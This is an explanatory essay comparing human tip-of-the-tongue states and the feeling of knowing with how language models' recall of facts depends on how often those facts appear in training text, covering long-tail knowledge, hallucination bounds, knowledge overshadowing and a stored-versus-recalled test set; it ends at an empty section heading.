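When someone searches for a name, a wrong one can keep coming to mind. According to the blocking account, which Jones traces to the psychologist Robert Woodworth, the wrong name causes the failure because the search reaches a similar word and cannot get past it. In *Phonological Disruption in Word Production*, Jones borrowed two medical terms for the similar word, which could be a pathogen that causes the failure or a sequela that results from it.

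Jones tested whether similar words block the answer by supplying them himself. People heard a definition, such as "Something out of keeping with the times in which it exists" (the answer is "anachronism"), followed immediately by a cue word, such as "abnormality". Alan Brown reports that in the 1989 version, cues that resembled the answer only in sound led to tip-of-the-tongue states 13% of the time, and cues that resembled it in both sound and meaning did so 12% of the time. The rate was 8% for cues that resembled it only in meaning and 7% for unrelated cues. Jones took the higher rates for similar-sounding cues as support for blocking.

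The experiment had a flaw that turned out to matter. It used a different set of definitions for each kind of cue, so an apparent difference between cues could have been a difference between words. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, used 36 of Jones's definitions, some slightly reworded, and paired each with every kind of cue across three groups of participants. They also counted correct answers, which Jones had not reported. In one experiment, 411 students saw the cue straight after the definition. In another, 348 students saw it only if they had tried and failed to find the word.

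| Cue | Correct answers when the cue came at once | Correct answers after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | 1,013 | 108 |
| Similar meaning | 951 | 49 |
| Unrelated | 917 | 28 |

Similar-sounding words helped in both experiments. When the cue came immediately, the benefit was only about 2 percentage points over an unrelated word. After a failed attempt, a similar-sounding cue produced nearly four times as many correct answers as an unrelated one.

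Meyer and Bock could also explain Jones's result. He had paired the unrelated cues with easier definitions. Before any cue appeared, students in the second experiment answered those definitions about 70% more often than the ones he had paired with similar-sounding cues. When Meyer and Bock returned to his pairing, similar-sounding cues appeared to block recall, with students giving 375 correct answers after them and 577 after unrelated cues.

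Other findings also count against blocking as the usual cause. Meyer and Bock cite several studies in which people were more likely to find a missing word when given its correct first letter than when given a wrong one. In the diary studies, no related word came to mind in about half of tip-of-the-tongue states. *Is Lexical Retrieval in Speech Production like Recall or Recognition?* (MacAndrew, Harley and Colgan, 2000) describes an earlier study by Harley and Bown, which controlled for length and frequency. People had more difficulty with words like "corpse", which have few similar-sounding neighbours, than with words like "cage", which have many. If similar words got in the way, the words with many neighbours should have been harder.

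The blocking account is better at explaining why people stay stuck. Burke and colleagues argued against it, but in their own diary data people took about three times as long to find the word when a related one had come to mind. The related word may have held them up, or a longer search may have given wrong words more time to appear. Alan Brown found in 1979 that people were slower and less likely to find an answer if they saw a related word first. Later experiments suggest that this happens only when people think the related word might be the answer, as people searching for a name often do.

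People also get stuck on the same word more than once. When they do, the same similar-sounding words tend to come back, according to the title of *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*. A supporter of blocking would say that practice has made the wrong word easier to recall than the right one. The repetition also fits a transmission deficit. If a link is still weak, the person may recall the same few sounds as last time, and those sounds will suggest the same wrong words.

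Gardiner and colleagues found in 1973 that people were more likely to recall a word in a later test if it had been on the tip of their tongue. When they had found the word themselves, they later recalled it 59% of the time after a tip-of-the-tongue state, compared with 27% without one. When the experimenter had supplied the word, the figures were 49% and 36%. *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* still describes blocking versus transmission deficit as a longstanding debate. On the evidence here, weak links better explain how the failure starts, and wrong words may then prolong it.

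### Why more of these states can mean better memory

Meyer and Bock pointed out a problem with using the number of tip-of-the-tongue states as a measure of difficulty. People who don't report one may have recalled the word at once or may have no idea what it is. More tip-of-the-tongue states could therefore mean that people are failing to recall words they would otherwise have produced, or that they are getting close to words they would otherwise have missed entirely.

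Gollan and Brown (2006), in *From tip-of-the-tongue (TOT) data to theoretical implications in two steps*, turned this into a general argument, which their subtitle sums up as "When more TOTs means better retrieval". To have a word on the tip of the tongue, a person must first identify it and then fail to produce its form. The rate is therefore a product:

P(tip of the tongue) = P(identifies the word) × P(fails to produce the form, given that the word was identified)

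A rarer word should lower the first probability and raise the second, so their product can rise or fall. The invented numbers below show how.

| Word | Identifies it | Then fails on the form | Tip of the tongue | Recalls it | Does not know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.25 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Very rare | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6% | 4% | 90% |

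Tip-of-the-tongue states are most common for words of middling frequency. The second step is far more likely to fail for very rare words, but people seldom get that far with them. Similarly, someone with a large vocabulary identifies more rare words and so has more chances to get stuck.

Real data fit the argument in part. Researchers have usually looked for tip-of-the-tongue states using rare words, assuming that those cause the most trouble. But in the diary studies that Alan Brown reviews, people mostly rated the words they had been stuck on as familiar. Brown suggested that the state is unlikely above and below certain word frequencies, and called for laboratory work to find those limits. *Impact of knowledge and age on tip-of-the-tongue rates* found that people who knew more had more tip-of-the-tongue states. Older adults had more than younger ones, but the difference was no longer significant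 once the analysis controlled for knowledge.

That last result fits poorly with the idea that age weakens the links to sound, and it conflicts with the finding that older adults fail more often at the second step. The two studies measure slightly different things, since one adjusts a total for the person's general knowledge and the other counts failures only among the words that person identified. Gollan and Brown's approach favours the second method because it isolates the step that the transmission deficit hypothesis is about.

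The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion about frequency. In the invented table, tip-of-the-tongue states as a share of identified words rise from 2% for the common word to 25% and then 60% for the two rarer words. As a share of all failures to produce the word, they fall from about 66% to 50% and then 6%. The rising figures show whether rare words are hard to retrieve once identified, while the falling figures measure how likely a given failure is to be a recall failure. Barry and colleagues compared tip-of-the-tongue states only with successful recall and left out the names that people didn't know, so their results belong with the rising figures.

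### What does the feeling of knowing rest on?

People can also judge their memory when nothing is on the tip of their tongue. In 1965 Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer one, they judged whether they would recognise the answer. They then took a recognition test on the same questions. Cleary and Schwartz call this the recall-judgment-recognition method, and report that the judgments accurately predicted which answers people would recognise. Later studies have found the same.

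Alan Brown describes two differences between this feeling of knowing and a tip-of-the-tongue state. People report a feeling of knowing in reply to an experimenter's question, but a tip-of-the-tongue state comes unasked. A feeling of knowing also concerns recognising the answer later, while someone with a word on the tip of their tongue expects to recall it. Yaniv and Meyer's participants sometimes gave a word a high feeling-of-knowing rating even though they said it was not on the tip of their tongue.

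In these studies, "accurate" means better than chance, which can still be far from perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person fails on 100 questions and says they would recognise the answer to 50 of them. On a test with four options, they pick the right answer for 35 of those 50 and for 20 of the other 50. The feeling of knowing is clearly informative, but its AUROC is only 0.65. Part of the shortfall comes from lucky guesses. With four options, a person who knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, so about 10 of the 20 correct answers given without a feeling of knowing would be lucky guesses. If we could remove all the lucky guesses in both groups, the AUROC would be about 0.71.

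The simplest explanation of this accuracy is direct access, meaning that people detect the memory itself even though they cannot retrieve it. Brown and McNeill's account works this way, since the student finds the card and sees part of the word on it. In Rastle and Burke's network, too, activating the word's unit produces the feeling of knowing. If people do have direct access, a person who feels that they know a word should almost always have it in memory.

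Other psychologists think that people judge whether they know something from clues, usually without noticing. One clue is how familiar the question seems. In experiments that Reder and Ritter published in 1992, people practised arithmetic problems, then had to decide very quickly whether to retrieve or calculate the answer to each new one. Their sense of knowing rose with their exposure to the parts of a problem, and they often chose to retrieve when familiar numbers appeared with a different operation, even though they had never seen the answer.

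Koriat argued in 1993 that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind as they search for it. He had people memorise short strings of letters, then asked them to recall whatever letters they could and to judge whether they would recognise the whole string. The more letters they produced, the stronger their feeling of knowing, whether or not the letters were correct. The feeling was still accurate on the whole, because most of the letters that came to mind were correct.

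These explanations are compatible, since a person could react to a familiar question and then to the results of their search. Cleary and Schwartz report that the recent consensus has moved away from direct access for tip-of-the-tongue states too. On the current view, the processes behind the feeling are correlated with retrieval but not directly caused by it. Huebert and colleagues' result fits this view, because if being in the state makes people more willing to offer fragments, the fragments could be an effect of the feeling instead of its source. If the suggested explanation of Rastle and Burke's result is right, their students were also making an inference from the circumstances of the test. They reported words on the tip of their tongue because they knew they had recently seen the answers.

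The difference matters because an inferred feeling of knowing is wrong in predictable cases. Most people will find almost any question about Einstein familiar. Asked for his mother's birthday, they may feel that they would recognize it, even if they have never read it. People can be familiar with a subject without having seen a particular fact about it, so false feelings of knowing should be most common for obscure facts about famous people. If the feeling came from the stored date, Einstein's fame would make no difference. On Koriat's account, false feelings of knowing should also be strong when a question brings a lot of wrong information to mind, as a question about a common misconception would.

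A feeling of knowing can therefore be a useful guide to memory even if it doesn't come from the stored answer, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it does. Similarly, an internal signal in a language model that separates right answers from wrong ones might depend on whether the model has stored the fact, or only on how common the name in the question is. The two would look much alike over a mixed set of questions, because the model is also more likely to have stored facts about common names. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the familiarity of the question while keeping knowledge of the answer the same, as Reder and Ritter did with their arithmetic problems.

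## Does frequency in the training text predict which facts models get wrong?

Psychologists have to use samples of text to estimate what a person has read. Some language models have public training data, so researchers can search all of it and count how often a fact appears. But those appearances can be hard to recognise. One document may say that Dante was born in Florence, another may call the city the poet's birthplace, and a third may mention Dante and Florence without connecting them.

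### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the main entity in a question and the entity in its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on quiz questions from TriviaQA. It got about 25% right when around 10 of its training documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The number of documents that mentioned just one entity predicted accuracy much less well.

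Models might do worse on rare facts because the questions are harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered another set of questions when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, so confusing wording is unlikely to explain the models' failures.

For a firmer test, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus called C4, then trained a second model on the same corpus with some documents removed. They took 100 quiz questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document that mentioned both entities for any of these questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. The two models differed little on questions with few documents, because the first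 model had seldom answered those correctly either. The second model also had 30% less training, but this made it only slightly worse overall. The experiment is good evidence that the relevant documents cause a model to know these facts.

The document counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant.

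In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) estimated how often people write about a subject from its monthly Wikipedia page views, which are easier to collect. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film. Across ten models, the correlation between the logarithm of the subject's page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a small open model to about 0.4 for a version of GPT-3.

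Mallen and colleagues found that popularity hardly mattered for some kinds of fact. Models did well on questions about which country something was in, even when the subject was obscure. A model can often guess the country from the name, and it will sometimes be right if it always gives the most common answer. Frequency should predict errors best for facts that can't be guessed.

### Do larger models learn rarer facts?

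Both teams doubted that larger models would solve the problem. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues extended a line through BLOOM's results to estimate how large a model must be to do well on rare facts. Their estimate is one quadrillion parameters in one place and over a quintillion, a thousand times as many, in another. Both figures deserve little weight because they extrapolate so far beyond the data.

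Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have started training sets of models on the same text so that differences in data don't affect the comparison. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested each fact by turning every possible answer into a statement and taking the one the model rated most probable as its answer. On facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences in the training text, the models scored between 26% and 33%, and the larger ones did better. On more frequent facts they scored between 79% and 89%, and size made no consistent difference.

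Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found nearly the opposite in 12 models with up to a billion parameters, also trained on Wikipedia. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks of text, but hardly any better on rarer facts.

These results are compatible if accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, as recall does in ACT-R. Extra parameters then help most with facts in the steep middle of the curve, and which facts those are depends on the test. Christoph and colleagues' models only had to rank the right answer first among several options, so they were already near the top of the curve on frequent facts. Gottesman and colleagues' models had to produce the answer themselves and got only about 7% of PopQA questions right, which suggests that rare facts were still at the bottom.

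### Size and topic frequency in one equation

Smith, Shock and colleagues (May 2026) combined model size and topic frequency in a single equation in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models, including some in versions with and without thinking, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. To estimate how often each topic appears in training text, they counted the works about it in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly literature. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for "energy" to 32 for "school dropout prevention in rural areas".

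SourceVerify, an automated service, compared about 8,900 references with online indexes. A reference gained points for a correct title, author list, year, publisher or identifier and lost points for details that contradicted the record. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the work was to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

Human reviewers checked 288 of the references, and 94% of their ratings agreed with SourceVerify's. Every disagreement was over a real paper that SourceVerify had failed to confirm, so it accepted no fabricated references in this sample. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, and his co-authors left his ratings out of these figures.

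They fitted the equation to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The equation explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds the other 18 percentage points. Within single model families, the equation explains between 74% and 94% of the variance, but each family has only three to six models. The table shows the equation's predictions.

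| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A model with 70 billion parameters should do about as well on the rare topic as one with 8 billion does on the common topic. The smallest model scores only 0.17 lower on the rare topic than on the common one, because it does badly on both, but the middle model scores 0.32 lower.

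Smith and colleagues also give straight-line slopes, which are easier to use by hand. Each tenfold drop in the number of works on a topic lowers quality by 0.080, so a thousandfold drop lowers it by 3 × 0.080 = 0.24. Among Llama models, each tenfold increase in parameters raises quality by 0.224. Recovering 0.24 therefore takes 0.24/0.224 ≈ 1.07 tenfold increases, or about 12 times the parameters. The logistic equation, which pools all four model families, gives about 9 times.

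The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the school dropout topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

Their explanation for the curve starts from superposition, the finding that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. In this account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from everything else. Exposure strengthens the signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. The results fit this explanation, but other theories in which model size and exposure both raise the odds of recall could produce a similar curve.

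Within a topic, fame also affects which works a model recalls. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A one-billion-parameter Llama model gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

The topic slope may not reflect exposure to individual facts alone. A model asked for ten references on climate change can choose the ten it learned best from over a million works, but only 32 works cover rural school dropout. The rare topic has fewer correct answers as well as less text about each, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count mixes the two. The relevance rating may widen the gap, because a real paper about school dropout in general could lose points for not being about rural schools.

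Differences in training also matter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05 without thinking, although they are the same size and answered the same questions.

### Twelve languages

Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-7B, a fully open model trained mostly on English, whose training text they could search. They asked the model about 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages and counted the documents in which the subject and answer appeared together. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled a fact, and the correlation was just as strong after 30,000 of the 400,000 training steps they examined.

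A correlation of 0.93 with a probability describes groups of facts, and individual facts are harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In English, this cut-off was 108 documents, and it correctly predicted the outcome for 82% of facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would do nearly as well.

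In Arabic, the best cut-off was 3,485 documents, which classified 83% of facts correctly. Nearly all the errors were facts that the model recalled even though they fell below the cut-off. Such errors were common in every language except English. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to transfer, in which the model learns a fact in English and can use it in another language. Many involved relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so some may have been lucky guesses.

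Facts seem to transfer weakly between languages when researchers control how often a model sees each one. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, for example about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each into the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language. When they tested a small model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the language not being tested counted as 0.9% of an exposure in the tested language, so it would take about 110 English exposures to equal one in Arabic. The percentage rose to 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

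Gaber and colleagues found no transfer even between two copies of English that used different tokens for the same words. The copies didn't differ in grammar or culture, so those differences can't explain the result. Shared tokens may also explain why Liu and colleagues found wider transfer between languages that use the Latin alphabet, since many names are spelled the same in those languages. A fact that appears 1,000 times in Arabic could still be a rare fact when the question is in English.

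### How many exposures does a model need?

Researchers can also watch a model learn by inserting invented facts into its training text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added passages about fictional subjects, including a government of Mars, to the training text of partly trained versions of OLMo. After each exposure, the probability the model gave to the missing words in a test sentence jumped, then declined as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

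Chang and colleagues propose a learnability threshold to explain why models miss rare facts. If a fact reappears before the gain from its last appearance has faded, the gains add up until the model can produce the fact. If it reappears later, the model starts from nothing each time, and further training on text with the same gaps won't help. On this account, the spacing of mentions matters as well as their total number. Ten mentions close together in training could make a fact recallable for a while, whereas the same ten spread over months of training might leave almost no trace.

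The threshold is still a hypothesis, based on extending forgetting curves for invented facts. Frequency also doesn't sharply divide the facts a model learns from those it forgets. Gottesman and colleagues compared successive versions of their billion-parameter model during training and found that it had learned 8% of the facts that appeared in 1 to 10 chunks, while forgetting 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

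Gaber and colleagues first tested their invented facts in one language at a time. With no exposure to the facts, the models scored around chance on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, much as it does in the human word data.

The number of exposures needed also depends on how varied they are. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that trained on one repeated statement of a fact often gave only approximately correct answers to questions that required using it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Models that trained on varied examples of the same facts did better under strict marking. Chang and colleagues found that identical copies raised probabilities more than paraphrases did at first, but the gains faded faster and ended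 at a level similar to those from paraphrases. A model may therefore learn less from a hundred copies of one press release than from a hundred independent articles.

*Rewriting History* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers added or removed training documents relevant to real facts. Generally, adding documents helped models learn a fact and removing them hindered it. But models failed to learn some facts after the additions and learned others despite the removals, so there is no fixed number of exposures after which a model knows a fact.

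### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the errors of a base model, a model with only pretraining. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples.

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about 4 million well-known people, who appear 20 times each, and the other 20 million are about people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%.

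The theorem builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear only once. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source would therefore concern people who were not in the training data. A base model learns to imitate its training text, and here every answer in that text is a date. For an unfamiliar person, the model therefore gives a date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

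The full result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. With 364 wrong dates, the first correction is 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million examples, the second is 1.5 points. The model must then get at least 18% of the questions wrong, less δ. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the second correction would be 11.8 points and the floor would fall to about 7.7%.

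The unavoidable errors in the example concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, not people whose birthdays appear once. The once-seen birthdays only provide an estimate of how many are missing. A model could memorise every birthday in its training data and still be wrong about 20% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that some algorithm can come close to this minimum error rate. Real models can do much worse because they also get some facts in their training data wrong.

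The singleton rate also differs from the share of people who appear once. In the example, that share is 20 million out of 24 million, or 83%. Kalai and colleagues blur the difference when they illustrate the result with a case where 20% of "birthday facts" appear once.

The minimum error rate depends on δ being small. δ is computed from the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, by comparing how often they occur in the training distribution with how often they occur in the model's output. Pretraining tends to make these two frequencies agree. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Post-training can also increase δ, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains after post-training largely to how developers grade models.

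Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out questions and "I don't know" answers. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship with simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the rate in some cases and made the model less well calibrated. This fits the theorem, since only a model with a larger δ can go below the floor.

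*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that developers could estimate a model's hallucination rate from simple statistics of its training data if the model is well enough calibrated. For a real corpus, they would first have to decide which differently worded statements express the same fact.

### When a frequent fact displaces a rarer one

Models also make mistakes about facts that are not especially rare. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. His name appears with "North Korea" so often that the word "singer" had too little influence on the answer, an effect the paper calls knowledge overshadowing.

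Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial statements made of random tokens. They paired groups of statements that shared most of their tokens but had different endings. One group in each pair had 2 to 100 times as many statements as the other. They counted how often a model gave the common ending when the rarer one was correct, and divided this by how often it gave the common ending correctly.

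The ratio rose linearly with the logarithm of relative frequency. Overshadowing was also worse when the distinguishing words, such as "singer" in the question about North Korea, made up a smaller part of the prompt.

How often a fact appears in the training text can't by itself predict such errors. Suppose 500 documents name the author of a certain paper on scaling laws, and 50,000 name Jared Kaplan as the author of a more famous one. The first fact is not particularly rare by the usual measures, but the competing fact is 100 times as common. DeepSeek-V3 made this kind of error when it answered "Kaplan" to a question about who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". Zhang and colleagues could not search DeepSeek's training data, so the example illustrates overshadowing but doesn't prove that it caused the mistake.

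Overshadowing also got worse in larger models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Smith and colleagues, because a larger model could recall more references across 24 topics and still confuse two nearly identical statements more often. Zhang and colleagues also used random tokens, so their models had no other knowledge that might have helped them tell the statements apart. Their result is a reason to doubt that size alone will fix this kind of error, but it doesn't show that larger models know fewer rare facts.

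### Choosing a measure of exposure

The studies above use the word "frequency" for several different quantities, each of which leaves something out.

| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | Ignores the particular fact and the model's training text |
| Documents that mention the subject and answer | Many don't state the fact |
| Sentences that mention the subject and answer | Misses a fact spread over two sentences |
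| Scholarly works on a topic | Mixes repetition of facts with the number of facts |
| Inserted statements of an invented fact | Exact, but artificial |

Gottesman and colleagues compared several of these measures on the same model. They annotated all of English Wikipedia so that a search for the Buffalo Bills football team would also find passages that called it "the Bills" or "the team". The number of chunks that mentioned both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy on PopQA better than page views or counts of either entity alone did. This also held for models trained on more than Wikipedia.

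Page views are least reliable when a famous subject has an obscure attribute. If a singer's page receives a million views a month but only three documents name her primary school, a question about the school would seem easy based on page views but hard based on the number of documents.

Even a perfect count of mentions would not capture differences in how they refer to the entities in a fact. For facts that appeared in more than 10 chunks, Gottesman and colleagues found that a somewhat larger share of mentions named both entities explicitly when the model answered correctly. A model may learn less about Donald Trump from a sentence about "the 47th president" than from one that uses his name.

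For a model with open training data, the number of passages that link the subject to the answer is the best of these measures, especially when combined with the kind of fact and the frequency of the closest competing answers. For a closed model, page views may be the only practical choice. Neither measure can show whether a fact the model misses is absent from its parameters or stored but not recalled.

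## Are rare facts absent from the model, or stored and not recalled?

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to recall it, but the remedies differ. More training text or a larger model can help if the fact was never stored, while a recall failure requires better ways of retrieving it. Calderon and colleagues built a test set called WikiProfile to tell the two apart, and concluded that the strongest models they tested had stored nearly all the facts in the set, including the rare ones.

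### Five profiles of a fact

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts, which Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two test encoding. The model sees the passage up to "along with bassist" and has to complete it, or sees the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.
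- Four test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a conversational wording.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Calderon and colleagues put these questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking. They collected eight responses each time, about 4.5 million in all. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the first two tasks, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions. Models always do the encoding tasks without thinking, because they might use it to work out an answer they haven't stored.

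The results sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

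Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively. These include 26% and 34% of the facts that the models cannot recall directly (the second and third rows combined). Even with thinking, they fail to recall 11% and 12%.

In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues infer that size improves storage more than recall. But a model can only fail to recall a fact it has stored, just as a person has to identify a word before it can be on the tip of their tongue, so larger models have more chances to fail at recall. Size seems to help with both storage and recall, since the smallest model directly recalls about 6% of the facts it has stored and the largest about 47%.

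### Rare and popular facts

Calderon and colleagues measured the effect of popularity by comparing facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and directly recalls 84.6% of those. For rare facts, the figures are 94.5% and 63.3%. The model therefore directly recalls about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones.

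| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and directly recalled | 84.2% | 59.8% | −24.4 |
| Stored but not directly recalled | 15.3% | 34.7% | +19.4 |
| Not stored | 0.5% | 5.5% | +5.0 |

By this count, about four fifths of the extra misses on rare facts involve facts the model has stored. Kandpal and colleagues described the same weakness as difficulty learning rare facts. Both accounts can be right, because the earlier work tested older models. In a small model such as Gemma3-4B, rare facts are much less likely than popular ones to be stored at all.

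WikiProfile also includes only facts that are on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text. A birthday that appeared once in a local obituary is far rarer than any of these facts, so we can't infer from the 94.5% whether a model has stored it.

### How far the result depends on the definitions

One objection is that storage is close to its ceiling, at 99.5% for popular facts, which compresses any gap between popular and rare facts. Measured in odds, the scale ACT-R's recall equation uses, rarity hurts storage more than recall. The odds that Gemini-3-Pro has stored a fact fall twelvefold, from 199 to 1 for popular facts to about 17 to 1 for rare ones. The odds that it directly recalls a stored fact fall only about threefold, from 5.5 to 1 to 1.7 to 1.

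The twelvefold figure is very imprecise, though, because the model is missing only about two of the popular facts (0.5% of 430, which is a fifth of 2,150). Readers also need the percentages to see where the errors come from, since 35% of rare facts is a lot more than 5.5%.

A more serious problem is that the pass rules are easier to meet for encoding than for knowledge. Suppose passing one test of a fact had no bearing on passing another. The published figures would then arise if 93% of popular facts and 77% of rare ones passed each encoding task, while 96% of stored popular facts and 89% of stored rare ones passed each knowledge question. Rarity would lower the pass rate by 16 percentage points on an encoding task and only 7 on a knowledge question, which would reverse the conclusion. Real results on the same fact are correlated, especially for the two encoding tasks, which share a passage,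 so the truth should lie between this extreme and the published gap.

Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from half of the gradable responses to as high as 99%. They still found that the strongest models had encoded nearly everything and that recall failures were common. This suggests that these findings don't depend on the pass mark, but the check didn't vary the either-of-two and all-of-four rules. They also compared the formal and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference.

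GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of the facts it has stored when tested only on the two direct questions, which ask for the item that comes later in the source text. Requiring the two reverse questions as well lowers this to about 65%, which roughly doubles the share of stored facts it fails to recall, from about 17% to 35%. But even 17% is more than three times the share of facts that GPT-5 hasn't stored.

A model could also guess the answer from the passage, which is typically about 100 words long. Someone who knows Scottish bands, for example, might come up with Bobby Paterson from the description alone. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and Gemma3-1B was counted as encoding only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't make the answers obvious. A larger model could still guess better because it knows more about the subject. A stronger control would use passages about events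 after the model's training ended, so any correct answer would have to be a guess.

Tests without the passage give better evidence against guessing. In models trained to think, thinking turns 40 to 65% of the encoded but not directly known facts into known ones, compared with at most 20% of the facts that failed the encoding tasks. If models passed the encoding tasks only by guessing from the passage, passing shouldn't predict so well what they can recall without it. Some of this link could still arise because some facts are easier on every test.

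The grading is a smaller concern, because GPT-5 agreed with the original grader, Gemini-2.5-Pro, on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses. We can safely conclude that these models store many rare Wikipedia facts that they don't directly recall. The exact split between absent facts and stored facts that aren't recalled depends too heavily on the pass rules to be relied on much.

### Facts asked in reverse

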